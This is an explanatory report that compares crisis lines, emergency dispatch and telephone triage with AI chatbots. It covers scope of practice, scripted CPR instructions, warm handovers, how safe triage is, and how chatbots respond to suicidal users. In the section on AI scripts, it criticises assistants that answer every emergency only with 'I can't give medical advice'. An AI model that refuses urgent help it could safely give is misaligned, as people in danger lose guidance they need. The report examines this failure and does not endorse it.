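# What AI assistants can learn from how crisis lines, telephone triage and emergency dispatchers state and keep their limits

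## Who are these helpers, and what is a scope of practice?

Crisis counselors, emergency dispatchers and telephone triage staff help people in danger by voice or text. They usually don't know the person, and they cannot examine them or sit with them. Their training and written rules limit how much help they can give. Beyond those limits they have to bring in somebody else, and doing that well is a large part of the job.

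General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now have similar conversations, although their makers did not build them as crisis services. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who turned to chatbots in a mental health crisis, defines such a crisis as a time when distress overwhelms a person's capacity to cope, and describes chatbots as "de facto crisis support tools". Crisis lines, telephone triage services and emergency dispatchers have had decades to work out what a remote helper should and should not attempt, so their rules are an obvious source of guidance, though not every rule suits a machine.

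### Crisis counselors

Anyone in the United States can reach the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline by calling or texting 988, free and at any hour, or by opening a chat on its website. More than 200 independent centers answer, according to *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a review by GAO, the auditor of the US Congress. A federal agency, the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), oversees the network, and a nonprofit, Vibrant Emotional Health, administers it. In May 2026, HHS, the US health department, announced that SAMHSA had awarded Vibrant $255 million for the work.

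The network routes a call by the caller's approximate location, a text by area code and a chat by zip code. If no local counselor answers within about two minutes, or five for texts and chats, the contact moves to a national backup center, where staff know less about clinics and services near the person. GAO found that between July 2022 and September 2025, local centers answered about 76 percent of calls, while backup centers answered about 58 percent of texts and chats. People who text or chat have therefore been less likely than callers to reach a counselor who knows their area.

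The counselors are paid staff or volunteers, and a clinical degree is not always required. WellSpace Health's recruitment page, *988 Sacramento Suicide & Crisis Lifeline*, lists a high school diploma only as "desired" and asks applicants to complete 60 hours of training in two weeks. SAMHSA's *Saving Lives in America* (2024) sets the minimum training for the whole network: core courses, at least eight live role-plays with a qualified trainer or supervisor, two simulated conversations, and 10 to 20 hours observing an experienced counselor. Each center writes its own curriculum around the network's clinical requirements, according to 988 Lifeline's training page.

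Permission to do the job comes from several sources. 988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Minimum Standards for Crisis Contact Centers* (2025) require a center to hold outside accreditation, carry liability insurance and sign a contract with Vibrant. States can add their own rules. The Washington State Department of Health's *988 Crisis Counselor Model Training Development* reports that training in the state has to satisfy the accreditors, state legislation and Vibrant. Vibrant can remove a center from the network or work with a center to take an individual counselor off the line.

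During a call, the counselor listens, asks about safety, helps the person make a safety plan, suggests local services and, if necessary, calls emergency services. If the person has had suicidal thoughts in the past day, the center must offer two follow-up conversations, the first within 24 to 72 hours.

### Emergency dispatchers

Emergency dispatchers answer calls to 911 in the United States and 999 in the United Kingdom. In the United States, counties, cities, police forces and fire departments run thousands of separate answering points. A British call goes first to an operator, who asks which service the caller wants and connects them to that service's control room. In busy centers, one person talks to the caller while a colleague sends the vehicles; "dispatcher" here covers both.

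Most dispatchers are not clinicians. They typically train through some weeks of classes and then supervised shifts, though American requirements vary by state. Their employer authorizes them to send help. For medical calls, a physician serving as medical director also approves the protocol, the written sequence of questions and instructions that the dispatcher follows. The protocol lets a person without medical training give pre-arrival instructions, which are scripted directions for the caller to carry out until responders arrive. Of the helpers described here, dispatchers can act most directly, because they can send an ambulance, a fire engine or a police car while the caller is still talking.

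### Telephone triage staff

Telephone triage means deciding, by phone or online, how urgently a person needs care and where they should get it, without examining them. Clinics, hospitals and insurers employ registered nurses to do it. These nurses have a professional education and a license, and they normally work from protocols that physicians have approved.

At NHS 111, by contrast, the English health service's line for urgent problems that may not be emergencies, call handlers with no clinical qualification take most calls first. They read questions from decision software called NHS Pathways and pass the call to a nurse, paramedic or other clinician when the answers require it.

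Either way, the call ends in a disposition, which is the outcome of triage, such as "call an ambulance" or "see a doctor within a day". A disposition is not a diagnosis, so a caller with chest pain learns how soon someone must see them but not what is causing the pain. Depending on the service, the person who reaches the disposition may also be able to book an appointment or ask the ambulance service to send a crew.

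### Warm transfer and cold referral

Counselors, dispatchers and triage staff often end conversations with a handover, which passes responsibility for the person to another helper. In a warm transfer, the first helper stays until the next one takes over. In a cold referral, the person gets only a phone number or link to use alone. This is not really a handover, because no other helper knows about the person yet.

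The 988 rules require every center to be able to make warm transfers and to accept them from outside organizations. Before making a transfer, counselors must give crisis counseling and wait until the immediate risk has eased. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, cites research in which warm handoffs worked significantly better than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety. That finding supports the rules, but it doesn't prove that warm transfers work better for suicidal adults.

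### Competence, authority and means

A scope of practice is the set of things a helper is trained, authorized and equipped to do. Helpers must refer or hand over anything outside it. Lawyers often use the phrase more narrowly, to mean what a professional license permits. For people who help at a distance, a license defines only part of the scope, and some of them don't have one.

A helper's scope of practice has three sources, which are better considered separately. Competence is what the helper knows how to do. Authority is what a license, a medical director or an employer permits. Means are what the helper can physically bring about, such as sending an ambulance or calling back the next day. These mostly coincide in a doctor's office, which is why people treat them as one, but they often differ on the telephone.

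Suppose a psychiatrist volunteers as a crisis counselor on a 988 line. She knows how to adjust a caller's antidepressant, and in her own clinic she may do so. Her center has not authorized her to prescribe anything, so on the line she has the competence to make that change but not the authority.

Suppose a dispatcher hears the signs of a stroke. The protocol gives the call a high priority, and the dispatcher may send an ambulance. Only the means are missing, because the nearest free ambulance is forty minutes away.

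An NHS 111 call handler, by contrast, may not know why the software asks whether the pain spreads to the arm. Clinicians wrote the questions and his employer authorizes him to act on the answers, so he can still have an ambulance sent without clinical competence of his own.

The distinction matters because each gap needs a different remedy. If a helper lacks competence, training or a good protocol can make up for it. If they lack authority, they need someone who has it. If they lack the means to help, such as a nearby ambulance, those means have to be built or paid for, and more training won't supply them.

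### An AI assistant in the same terms

In this report, an AI assistant is a general-purpose chatbot together with the product around it. The model is the trained network that writes the replies. The product includes the app, the detectors that scan conversations, the banners with helpline numbers, any human reviewers and anything else the company has added. Saltz and Leibowicz make a similar distinction and add a third layer, policy, for the rules that govern moderation and review. In Anthropic's Claude, for example, a separate classifier looks for suicide and self-harm content and triggers a crisis banner. The banner is part of the product, and the quality of the model's reply does not change what the banner can do.

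The model can discuss drug side effects, grief and tenancy law in one conversation, which few counselors could. It is harder to establish how well it responds to a suicidal person, partly because experts disagree about what a good response is. When clinicians rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), they agreed with one another 71 to 77 percent of the time. Competence can also vary within a conversation. Saltz and Leibowicz list the weakening of safeguards over long exchanges as a known problem. OpenAI estimated that its latest models of October 2025 stayed over 95 percent reliable on a set of difficult long conversations, by its own definition of a good reply.

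Chatbots compare worst with these helpers on authority. A chatbot has no license and no medical director. OpenAI consulted more than 170 clinicians, but a consultant gives advice, while a medical director approves a protocol and is responsible for it. A 988 volunteer has no license either, which shows that authority can come from other sources. The volunteer works under an accreditor, a network contract and a supervisor, while the chatbot's permission to handle these conversations comes largely from the company that sells it.

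A chatbot in an ordinary chat window usually cannot call anyone, confirm where the user is or check back the next day. A 988 counselor can see the caller's phone number, and the center has a duty to offer follow-up. Developers already connect models to email and other tools, so what an assistant can do outside the chat is largely a design decision.

Companies have been cautious about that decision. As of early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of none that passed self-harm cases to the police or to direct human support. In May, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a partial change. An adult user can name another adult in advance, who must accept the role. If the monitoring system detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this contact. A small trained team reviews the case, and the contact may then receive a short message that includes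 none of the chat's contents. OpenAI aims to finish the review in under an hour. The model could not do this without the detectors, reviewers and messaging system.

Such means may not work when somebody needs them. ChatGPT has a similar alert for the parents of teenagers. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported in October 2026 that its testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new parent-linked accounts and received no alerts. OpenAI disputes the test. It says that linking the accounts and activating the alerts can take hours, and that most of the tests may have ended before then (reported by Reuters and relayed in 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI首份青少年报告*, 2026). The testers' organization, Common Sense Media, replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough. Even if OpenAI is right, a parent who links an account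 in the evening may have no working alert that night.

Users also disagree about how much action they want an assistant to take. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), participants ranked six possible replies to a disclosure of suicidal thoughts. Immediate connection to a human was ranked first by 21.8 percent of them and last by 24.8 percent.

### How many people are involved

*988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026), from the health policy research organization KFF, counts 23.3 million contacts with 988 between its launch in July 2022 and March 2026: 15.8 million calls, 4.2 million texts and 3.4 million chats. This excludes about 3 million calls that went through to the Veterans Crisis Line. HHS gives a higher total of more than 25 million by May 2026, but doesn't explain what that includes beyond calls, texts, chats and videophone contacts. Since late 2025, monthly contacts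 have often been near or above 700,000.

The best-known figure for chatbots comes from OpenAI, which estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) applied that share to the 800 million weekly users OpenAI then reported to get 1.2 million people a week.

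That looks like about seven times 988's roughly 160,000 contacts a week, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. OpenAI counts people worldwide, while 988 counts contacts in one country, many of which have nothing to do with suicide. The 0.15 percent is also uncertain. Conversations like these are so rare that a detector sensitive enough to catch most of them will also flag some harmless ones, and OpenAI warned that the estimate could change materially. The order of magnitude still holds. Even if the true share were a third as large, about 400,000 such people would be using one company's product every week.

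Surveys show that a wider group of people bring chatbots problems short of a crisis. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* cites a nationally representative survey from late 2025 in which 19.2 percent of American adolescents and young adults had used a chatbot for mental health advice. Some people also use chatbots to help them stay safe. Of the 107 participants in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* for whom staying safe from suicidal or self-harm urges was very or extremely important, 61 percent said that AI helped with it often or almost every time. These figures are self-reported, and a survey of chatbot users will tend to miss people who found the chatbot useless and stopped using it.

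### The norms to compare

Seven norms recur across crisis lines, telephone triage and emergency dispatch. Staff help within a protocol, engage with a person before referring them anywhere, state their limits, and promise only what is certain. They complete the handover when someone else has to take over, seek the person's consent to what happens next, and submit their work to review. An AI assistant may be able to follow some of these norms with the competence it already has, but others depend on authority or means that someone would first have to give it.

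## How do dispatchers give medical help without being clinicians?

For a long time, most American dispatchers gave no medical help beyond sending an ambulance. Fire Engineering's *Zero Response Time Creating a Modern Medical Dispatching Program*, a trade magazine article from the early 1990s, opens with a kind of call that was still common then. A woman's four-month-old son has been convulsing for five minutes. An ambulance is coming, but she dials 911 again and begs to know what to do. The dispatcher apologizes, tells her "we can't give you any medical advice" and asks her to stay calm.

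The refusal looked cautious because the dispatcher was not a clinician and could not see the child, and bad advice might have injured him or led to a lawsuit. But some patients cannot wait. *Impact of dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation on neurologically intact survival* (Eberhard, Linderoth and colleagues, 2021) reports that when a heart stops, the chance of survival falls by 7 to 10 percent with every minute that passes without a defibrillator or cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). Pressing rhythmically on the chest, sometimes with rescue breaths, keeps blood moving and slows the fall to 3 to 4 percent a minute. Fire crews in San Jose, California, typically took three to five minutes to arrive, and until then only the caller could help.

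### From refusal to script

The first telephone instructions came from Phoenix, Arizona. *Emergency Medical Dispatch*, from the Emergency Medicine Residents' Association (EMRA), dates one of the earliest cases to 1975, when a paramedic in the dispatch center told a mother how to help her child, who had stopped breathing, and the child survived. StatPearls (2024), a medical reference work, dates the city's first organized effort to 1974.

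Few dispatch centers had a paramedic to put on the phone. In 1979, Jeff Clawson, an emergency physician and medical director, began work on a standard protocol for dispatchers, according to *The Dispatch Labs* from the International Academies of Emergency Dispatch (IAED), which he co-founded. His Medical Priority Dispatch System gave people without clinical training a clinician's questions and instructions to read aloud. It is now one of the best-known protocols. Early versions were sets of cards, but dispatchers now usually read it on a screen.

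In 1990 ASTM, an American standards organization, approved the first version of its standard F1258. The 1995 edition, *Standard Practice for Emergency Medical Dispatch*, is no longer current. It requires every agency that routinely takes medical emergency calls to have a dispatch program with physician oversight and a written protocol. It also lists liability among the "misconceptions" that had held dispatchers back. In a recent lecture, *EMS Dispatch*, the emergency physician William Fales asks instead whether a center might be liable for *not* offering instructions.

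San Jose began its program, the first in its county, in August 1991. A small team wrote the cards, consulting paramedics, city attorneys and other fire departments, and the county's medical director gave final approval. The department then trained its 30 civilian dispatchers in 40-hour courses. In the first six months, Fire Engineering reports, dispatchers talked callers through six births and at least one successful resuscitation.

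The change is still incomplete. According to Fales, about 54 percent of American primary answering points provide medical dispatch themselves. Some of the others transfer medical calls to a second center that does, so their callers can still get instructions.

### A call, step by step

The dispatcher first asks where the emergency is and confirms a callback number. The phone system often displays both, but a mobile phone may connect through a tower in another district, so the dispatcher asks anyway. With an address, the dispatcher can send help even if the line drops. The American Heart Association's 2025 guidelines, which Fales summarizes, put location before the questions that identify a cardiac arrest so that an ambulance can leave while the dispatcher continues asking questions.

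The dispatcher then asks key questions about the patient's age, what has happened, and whether the patient is conscious and breathing. The dispatcher uses the answers to choose one of about 35 categories of complaint, without trying to reach a diagnosis. Each category has its own questions, which a caller is likely to be able to answer. After an accident, for instance, ASTM recommends asking how far the patient fell rather than what the injuries are, because the caller may be a passer-by who only saw the fall.

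The caller's answers produce a priority code, which determines which vehicles go and whether they use lights and sirens. Local physicians and managers decide the response for each code in advance. In Clawson's system, a patient who is unconscious and not breathing gets the highest level, Echo.

Then the dispatcher gives pre-arrival instructions, such as how to press on a wound, cool a burn, help with a birth or take aspirin for chest pain. ASTM requires the same dispatcher to ask the questions and give the instructions, so that the caller deals with one person and the instructions are based on the caller's answers.

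ASTM lists "premature termination" of a call among the things a dispatcher must not do. It also isn't acceptable to only take a hysterical caller's address and send a crew. San Jose's more specific rules required the dispatcher to stay on the phone during CPR, choking or childbirth until firefighters arrived. Simpler instructions could take much less time. Over the first ten weeks, dispatchers spent an average of 78 seconds giving instructions.

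### Why improvised advice does not count

A dispatcher who remembers a first-aid course could skip the script and explain CPR from memory. ASTM calls this "telephone aid" and keeps it separate from pre-arrival instructions, even when the dispatcher is well trained and the advice is right. The objection is that improvised instructions "cannot be medically preapproved since they do not exist in written form".

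According to a 1994 federal publication that ASTM also quotes, telephone aid shows only that the dispatcher tried to provide some sort of care, not that the care was correct, effective or even necessary. By this definition, the Phoenix paramedic may well have been giving telephone aid. It worked, but a city can't rely on a paramedic happening to be near the phone.

A medical director's approval means that a physician has checked the instructions before anyone needs them and can adapt them to local conditions. It also means that every caller with the same problem should get the same advice, whoever answers, and that supervisors can compare a recorded call with the approved text. ASTM makes the medical director, who has a medical license, answerable for medical decisions that dispatchers carry out.

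For the same reason, ASTM forbids dispatchers to modify the protocol based on their own experience as responders. A fixed protocol helps dispatchers who lack that experience, though it can seem wasteful when the dispatcher is a former paramedic with twenty years on ambulances. Carly Staal, a dispatcher in St. Cloud, Florida, had never handled a cardiac arrest when a woman called about her 45-year-old daughter, who had stopped responding in a recliner. Staal followed the protocol, and the daughter walked out of the hospital about a week later, according to IAED's *The Scope Of Care*. IAED promotes these protocols and naturally chooses calls that went well, but the case shows how a script is meant to help a dispatcher facing an unfamiliar emergency. A colleague of Staal's recalls that before the protocols, dispatchers had to "pull questions out of thin air".

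### Does scripted help save lives?

Most of the evidence concerns CPR. Eberhard and colleagues reviewed 14 studies covering about 661,000 cardiac arrests outside hospitals. Four reported how many patients left the hospital with good brain function. The median was 4.4 percent when nobody gave CPR before an emergency crew arrived, 7.0 percent when a dispatcher guided the CPR, and 7.5 percent when bystanders started it on their own.

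Five studies adjusted for differences between patients, such as age and whether anyone saw the collapse. All five found better odds of surviving with good brain function after guided CPR than after none. The benefit ranged from 1.3 times the odds in a nationwide Japanese study to about 3.5 times in rural South Korea. The Japanese study included 88 percent of the patients in the review, so the lower figure deserves particular weight.

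One of the 14, *Telephone cardiopulmonary resuscitation is independently associated with improved survival* (2018), covered 2,310 adults in Arizona. After adjustment, the odds of survival were 1.64 times as high for patients whose callers received telephone instructions as for patients who got no CPR (95 percent confidence interval 1.16 to 2.30).

Another Arizona study, by Bentley Bobrow and colleagues, compared 2,334 cardiac arrests before and after two dispatch centers around Phoenix changed how they worked. The share of patients who got telephone-guided CPR rose from 43.5 to 52.8 percent, and the time to the first chest compression fell from 256 to 212 seconds (HealthDay, 2016). Survival rose from 9.1 to 12.0 percent. But the centers had introduced a new protocol together with training, call audits and feedback to dispatchers, according to Medical News Today, so we can't tell how much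 the protocol alone contributed. Other care may also have improved over those years.

All 14 studies in the review were observational, meaning nobody randomly assigned callers to receive instructions or not. The patients who got no CPR were also the least likely to have collapsed in front of someone or to have a heart rhythm that a defibrillator can correct, so they would have done worse anyway. Researchers can adjust only for the differences they measured.

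The effect of CPR instructions can be hard to measure. *Performance review of regional emergency medical service pre‐arrival cardiopulmonary resuscitation* lists why callers got no instructions in 113 cases where the dispatcher had recognized the need for CPR. The caller refused in 31 cases and was too distressed in 15, and in 16 the patient's body was already stiff. If a study counts patients like these as having had "no CPR", instructions will look more effective than they are.

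The benefit is still probably real, because chest compressions have a plausible mechanism and the adjusted results are in the same direction in several countries. A trial that withheld instructions at random would be hard to justify. But the evidence doesn't settle ASTM's claim, because no study compares scripted instructions with improvised ones. Every service in the review used a standard protocol, so the studies compare scripted help with no CPR or with CPR that bystanders began themselves. The case for approving instructions in advance rests mainly on reasoning about consistency and responsibility.

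### The words that open the instructions

A caller may decline to follow good instructions. In *We're going to do CPR*, Riou, Ball and colleagues (2018) studied how dispatchers introduced CPR to callers. They analyzed 424 emergency calls in which the dispatcher recognized a cardiac arrest, paramedics later confirmed it, and the caller was with the patient.

When dispatchers asked whether callers were willing, as in "do you want to do CPR?", 43 percent agreed. When they spoke of obligation, as in "we need to do CPR", 84 percent agreed. When they announced what would happen next, as in "we are going to do CPR", 97 percent agreed. Of 66 callers who initially declined, 25 agreed after the dispatcher made several attempts.

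The gap between 43 and 97 percent is large, but the dispatchers chose their own words. Some may have switched to a tentative question because the caller already sounded frightened or frail. In those calls, the caller's reluctance partly caused the wording. To test the effect of the wording itself, a trial would have to assign the phrases at random. In the meantime, changing the phrase is easy, and the authors recommend training dispatchers to use the firmer forms.

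*Caller resistance to perform cardio-pulmonary resuscitation in emergency calls for cardiac arrest*, a later paper by the same team (Riou, Ball and colleagues, 2020), suggests why the firmer wording helps. Explaining the purpose ("this is to help him in the meantime") seemed to persuade reluctant callers, while "it's up to you" did not. A frightened caller who is politely offered a choice may think that CPR is optional, or that they would be taking a risk on their own responsibility.

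Chatbots often end a reply by asking whether the user would like more help, but an offer like that is probably the wrong way to begin in a cardiac arrest. The firm wording suits this emergency because chest compressions do far less harm to someone who turns out not to need them than waiting does to someone in cardiac arrest. An assistant shouldn't necessarily announce decisions to a suicidal user, who can hear and answer and has a say in what happens.

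### What scripts cost

Callers often resist the dispatcher's questions. They want an ambulance, and each question seems to delay it. In *Raging Against the Protocols*, Braunschweiger (2016), who trains dispatchers, compares these callers to a passenger late for a flight whom an airline employee stops for an interview. He argues that callers resist because "they can't see what's in it for them". He recommends telling them early on, first that the dispatcher is going to help, then that a crew is being sent while they talk and that their answers will help the patient in the meantime. Dispatchers should say this only when it is true.

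Questions also take time. Dispatchers need about 75 seconds to recognize a cardiac arrest, and compressions start nearly three minutes into the call, according to *ChatCPR*, an article by the epidemiologist John Ayers in Sensible Medicine. Some of the delay comes from finding the address or moving the patient, and some from the script. *Experiences, challenges, and best practices of dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, a review of research, reports that language barriers added 44 seconds before CPR instructions began, and recommends simpler scripts with fewer questions.

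A caller's literal answer can also lead the dispatcher to the wrong part of the script. People in cardiac arrest sometimes gasp, which doctors call agonal breathing, so a caller may truthfully answer "yes" when asked whether the patient is breathing. In a pilot study in Ottawa, described in *An evaluation of 9-1-1 calls*, dispatchers recognized 56 percent of cardiac arrests, and agonal breathing accounted for half of those they missed. Dispatchers need to ask whether the patient is breathing *normally* and listen for gasps.

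Some services have shortened the script. In the "no-no-go" approach, the dispatcher asks whether the patient is conscious and breathing, and goes straight to CPR if both answers are no. EMRA credits the approach with earlier CPR. In a 2021 statement quoted by Fales, IAED objected that the two questions may do as a "bare minimum" where there is no structured protocol but are not optimal. IAED has an interest in the longer protocol, but it is right that two questions can miss a patient who gasps. The disagreement is about how much delay to accept for a more reliable answer. As a middle course, the American Heart Association currently advises dispatchers to assume cardiac arrest if the patient is unresponsive and breathing is absent or abnormal.

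### What would an approved script be for an AI assistant?

An assistant that answers every medical emergency with "I can't give medical advice, please call 911" makes the same mistake as the old dispatchers. The dispatcher who refused the mother had at least sent an ambulance. An ordinary chatbot can't, so it has to start by telling the user to call. If the call doesn't connect or the user is far from any ambulance, it should keep helping.

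For a cardiac arrest, the script could be short. The assistant would tell the user to call the emergency number on speaker, ask whether the person is responding and breathing normally, and tell the user to start compressions if the person is doing neither. Once a dispatcher answers, the assistant should stop giving instructions. ASTM wants one person to ask the questions and give the instructions, and a caller who hears two sets of instructions may follow neither properly. A physician could approve every word of the script, and the product could show it as fixed text, as it does a crisis banner.

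IAED and Priority Dispatch, which own the Clawson protocols on the dispatchers' cards, prohibit AI services from using them without a license (*Realizing AI's Potential While Respecting Intellectual Property Rights*, 2025).

Ayers and his colleagues first tested general-purpose AI models in simulated emergencies. According to UC San Diego's *AI-Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation*, the models gave on average 90 percent of the essential CPR steps and 70 percent of the more advanced ones, such as letting the chest rise fully between compressions. The researchers then built ChatCPR, a free AI agent, from dispatcher training materials and guidelines, and compared it with dispatchers on 12 real 911 calls. ChatCPR covered 100 percent of the essential steps and 99 percent of the advanced ones, while the dispatchers covered 85 percent and 63 percent.

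These results are strong, but they measure only whether the instructions contained the right steps. No bystander gave chest compressions on ChatCPR's instructions, and twelve calls is a small sample. A complete set of instructions could also be too much for a panicking caller, which a checklist would not detect. Still, the results make it hard to argue that an AI system can't have the knowledge to give CPR instructions, and the open questions are about approval and use.

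A general model that composes each reply is giving telephone aid by ASTM's definition. It draws on what it learned in training, and no medical director can have approved its exact words in advance. *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* records that Llama-3, an earlier model, responded to a question about cardiac arrest by recommending an intravenous catheter, which is no use to a bystander. Current models are much better, but they still improvise their replies.

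A model can be tested more thoroughly than dispatchers can, though. ASTM was worried about hundreds of dispatchers, each with different knowledge, whom nobody could test on every kind of call. A company can run one model through thousands of simulated emergencies before release, count the errors and repeat the test after every update. A medical director could then approve the system's tested behavior in a defined set of emergencies instead of approving a text. This new kind of approval would be weaker, because a test covers only a sample of what the model may write, while a card contains everything the dispatcher is supposed to read. Someone would also have to accept responsibility for the result. In July 2026 emergency medicine organizations called for something similar within their own field. ACEP's *Statement of Principles* (2026) requires physician-led governance of AI in emergency care.

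Human dispatchers don't always read the card word for word either. In the calls that Riou and colleagues studied, dispatchers introduced the same procedure in three different ways, and callers agreed to it at very different rates. The wording may therefore decide whether a caller acts, and approving only the medical content leaves the wording open. For an AI assistant, it makes sense to fix the wording of the few sentences on which a life may depend and let the model compose the rest, such as answering a question, calming the user, or working out how to get a heavy man off a soft bed.

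That division works best where experts agree on the steps, as they largely do for CPR, choking and severe bleeding. It is harder to apply when a user is suicidal, because clinicians often disagree about what a good reply is, as OpenAI's raters did. A medical director would therefore have much less agreed wording to approve. Fixed wording could cover the emergency number and a direct question about immediate danger. The model would still generate most of the conversation without a script, and the safety of that conversation would depend on how well the company had tested the model and who was answerable for it.

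## How does telephone triage advise people without diagnosing them, and how does AI triage compare?

A dispatcher can often recognize a cardiac arrest with two questions. Most people who call a health line have vaguer problems, such as a stomach ache or a child's fever, that could come from a trivial illness or a fatal one. A nurse often can't tell which over the phone, because she can't listen to the patient's chest or take a blood sample. Triage staff therefore work out how soon the person needs care, and from whom, without trying to diagnose the illness.

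### From the worst possibility down

Triage staff begin with the most dangerous explanation for a symptom, even when it is unlikely. They ask first about signs that the patient needs an ambulance, then about signs that the patient needs to go to hospital today, and so on to problems that people can treat at home. They stop at the first level that fits, because someone who needs an ambulance doesn't need a more precise answer. They then give interim advice on what to do until somebody sees the patient. They end the call with safety-netting, which means telling the caller which changes should make them seek help again, how to seek it and how soon.

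NHS Pathways, the software behind England's NHS 111, is a set of linked algorithms that work from symptoms and put questions about life-threatening problems early in the call, according to NHS Digital's *How it works*. Each outcome, or "disposition", specifies a level of care and a time frame, according to NHS Digital's *NHS Pathways clinical enquiries management process*. The NHS tells people who use the online version that they will not get a diagnosis, and that a longer series of questions usually means a less serious problem. NHS Digital calls the call handlers "health advisors". The software is used for more than 15 million calls a year, including those to the half of English ambulance services that use it, according to the Royal College of General Practitioners' page *NHS pathways national clinical governance group*.

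American services more often put a registered nurse on the line. Many of these nurses use the Schmitt-Thompson protocols, one set for children and one for adults, which cover over 98 percent of medical calls according to Schmitt-Thompson Clinical Content's *Office Hours Users Guide* (2026). Each protocol has 11 parts, including a definition of the symptom, first aid, triage questions, disposition levels and care advice. The publisher calls the protocols decision support, and its *Office-Hours Telehealth Triage Protocols User's Guide* (2024) has a section on additional factors that may influence the disposition. Nurses can therefore use their own judgment in a way that NHS 111 health advisors can't. The American Academy of Ambulatory Care Nursing, which publishes professional standards for telephone triage, also treats it as nursing practice rather than reading from a script.

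Nurses don't rewrite the protocols themselves, though. Schmitt-Thompson Clinical Content's *Frequently Asked Questions* estimates that 10 to 20 percent of medical call centers modify them, mostly in modest ways that a medical director or advisory board has approved.

### A call about chest pain

A 54-year-old man calls a nurse line because his chest has felt tight for twenty minutes. He has just eaten a large meal and wonders whether it's indigestion.

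The nurse opens the chest pain protocol. TriageLogic's *Chest Pain* (2015) covers pressure, squeezing or other pain anywhere from the collarbones to the bottom of the ribs, unless an injury caused it. The nurse first asks whether the man is struggling for each breath and whether he has passed out. Beside each question, the nurse sees the conditions it is meant to rule out, such as respiratory failure or shock. The man answers no to both, and the nurse then asks how long the pain has lasted and how old he is. Pain that lasts more than five minutes means "Call EMS 911 Now" if the caller is over 50, or over 30 with at least one risk factor, such as smoking, diabetes or high blood pressure.

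The nurse has finished the triage without having to decide which disease the man has. He may have indigestion, but she can't rule out a heart attack by phone, so she treats the call as if it could be one. Her questions still depend on medical knowledge, because whoever chose them had to know which diseases kill people with chest pain.

Her wording matters too. TriageLogic, a company that trains triage nurses, gives the example of Paula, who can't put weight on one leg. The nurse repeats the symptom, says Paula needs to be seen in an emergency room now and tells her to stay off the leg. She doesn't mention a fracture, although the hospital later finds a broken hip. Similarly, the nurse could tell the man with chest pain, "With pain that has lasted this long, you need an ambulance now." She could add that pain like his sometimes comes from the heart and that only tests can show whether it does.

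She should not tell him that he is having a heart attack, since a mistake would mean a frightening evening in the hospital. She should be even more careful not to tell him that it's probably the meal, because if she is wrong, he may go to bed and die.

The nurse in TriageLogic's example ends by asking Paula whether she is willing to call 911 right now. Riou and colleagues found that asking callers whether they were willing to do CPR went badly, and that announcing it worked much better. But a dispatcher stays on the line and can hear whether the caller starts compressions. A triage nurse may hang up before the patient does anything, so she needs to know about a refusal while she can still respond to it.

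If the caller is 28, has no risk factors and gets a sharp pain only when he coughs, the nurse works down through the less urgent questions and may end with an appointment or care at home. The most important step is then safety-netting, in which she tells him to call an ambulance if he struggles to breathe, faints or develops a pressure that won't go away. These warnings largely repeat the emergency questions he has just answered no to, because any of those answers could change overnight. NHS Digital's *NHS Pathways is a class 1 medical device* states explicitly that the system assesses only the symptoms present at the time of the call.

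At NHS 111, a health advisor would take either man through the questions on the screen. The advisor may not skip a question because the caller sounds fine, or offer a guess about the cause. Clinicians can guide the advisor or take over the call when needed, such as when a caller's other illnesses make the standard answers hard to interpret. About half of all calls go on to another urgent care provider, where a clinician, usually a nurse, typically rings the patient back and triages the problem again.

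### How safe is it?

The best-known review, *Safety of telephone triage in out-of-hours care* by Huibers and colleagues (2011), found that triage was safe in 97 percent of all calls and 89 percent of urgent calls across 13 studies of real patients. But in ten other studies, where callers pretended to have high-risk symptoms, staff handled only 46 percent of the calls safely.

Both results can be right because dangerous calls are rare, so an overall average barely reflects them. If 5 of every 100 callers are in danger and a service misses half of them, it still handles 97.5 percent of its calls safely. Researchers who study real patients also tend to judge safety partly by what happened afterwards, and some people wrongly told to wait by a nurse get better anyway or go to the hospital on their own. Simulated callers may also present unusually difficult cases. The 46 percent is therefore a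 poor estimate of how well staff handle real emergencies, but it shows that they can miss danger in calls designed to contain it.

To study where such calls go wrong, Derkx, Rethans and colleagues (2008), in *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling*, had simulated patients call 17 Dutch out-of-hours centers. The staff, who didn't know the patients were simulated, asked on average only 21 percent of the questions that experts had agreed were obligatory. They gave the right care advice in 58 percent of calls, and their safety-net advice was consistently poor. Some of the right advice must have been luck, because the staff hadn't asked enough questions to know what care was needed. Software that displays every question makes it harder for staff to skip them, but can't ensure that they listen to the answers.

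More recent research has not settled the matter. Lake, Georgiou and colleagues (2017) reviewed the existing systematic reviews in *The quality, safety and governance of telephone triage and advice services* because the evidence was too diffuse to give consistent lessons. Graversen, Christensen and colleagues (2020) scored recordings of real calls in *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage*. This newer method is useful because it shows whether staff asked the right questions even when the patient came to no harm.

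### Too low or too high

Under-triage means rating a case as less urgent than it is, and over-triage means rating it as more urgent. Without more information, a service can usually reduce one only by increasing the other. If the age in the chest pain question were 40 instead of 50, nurses would catch some heart attacks they now miss, but would also send ambulances to many more people with heartburn.

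Services accept a good deal of over-triage because a missed emergency can kill someone. Community Pharmacy Devon's *Pharmacy First Referrals Requiring Escalation* describes NHS Pathways as "a risk-averse system" and explains to pharmacists why some patients sent to them still need to go elsewhere. Even a cautious first decision can be wrong, so the next professional has to be able to correct it.

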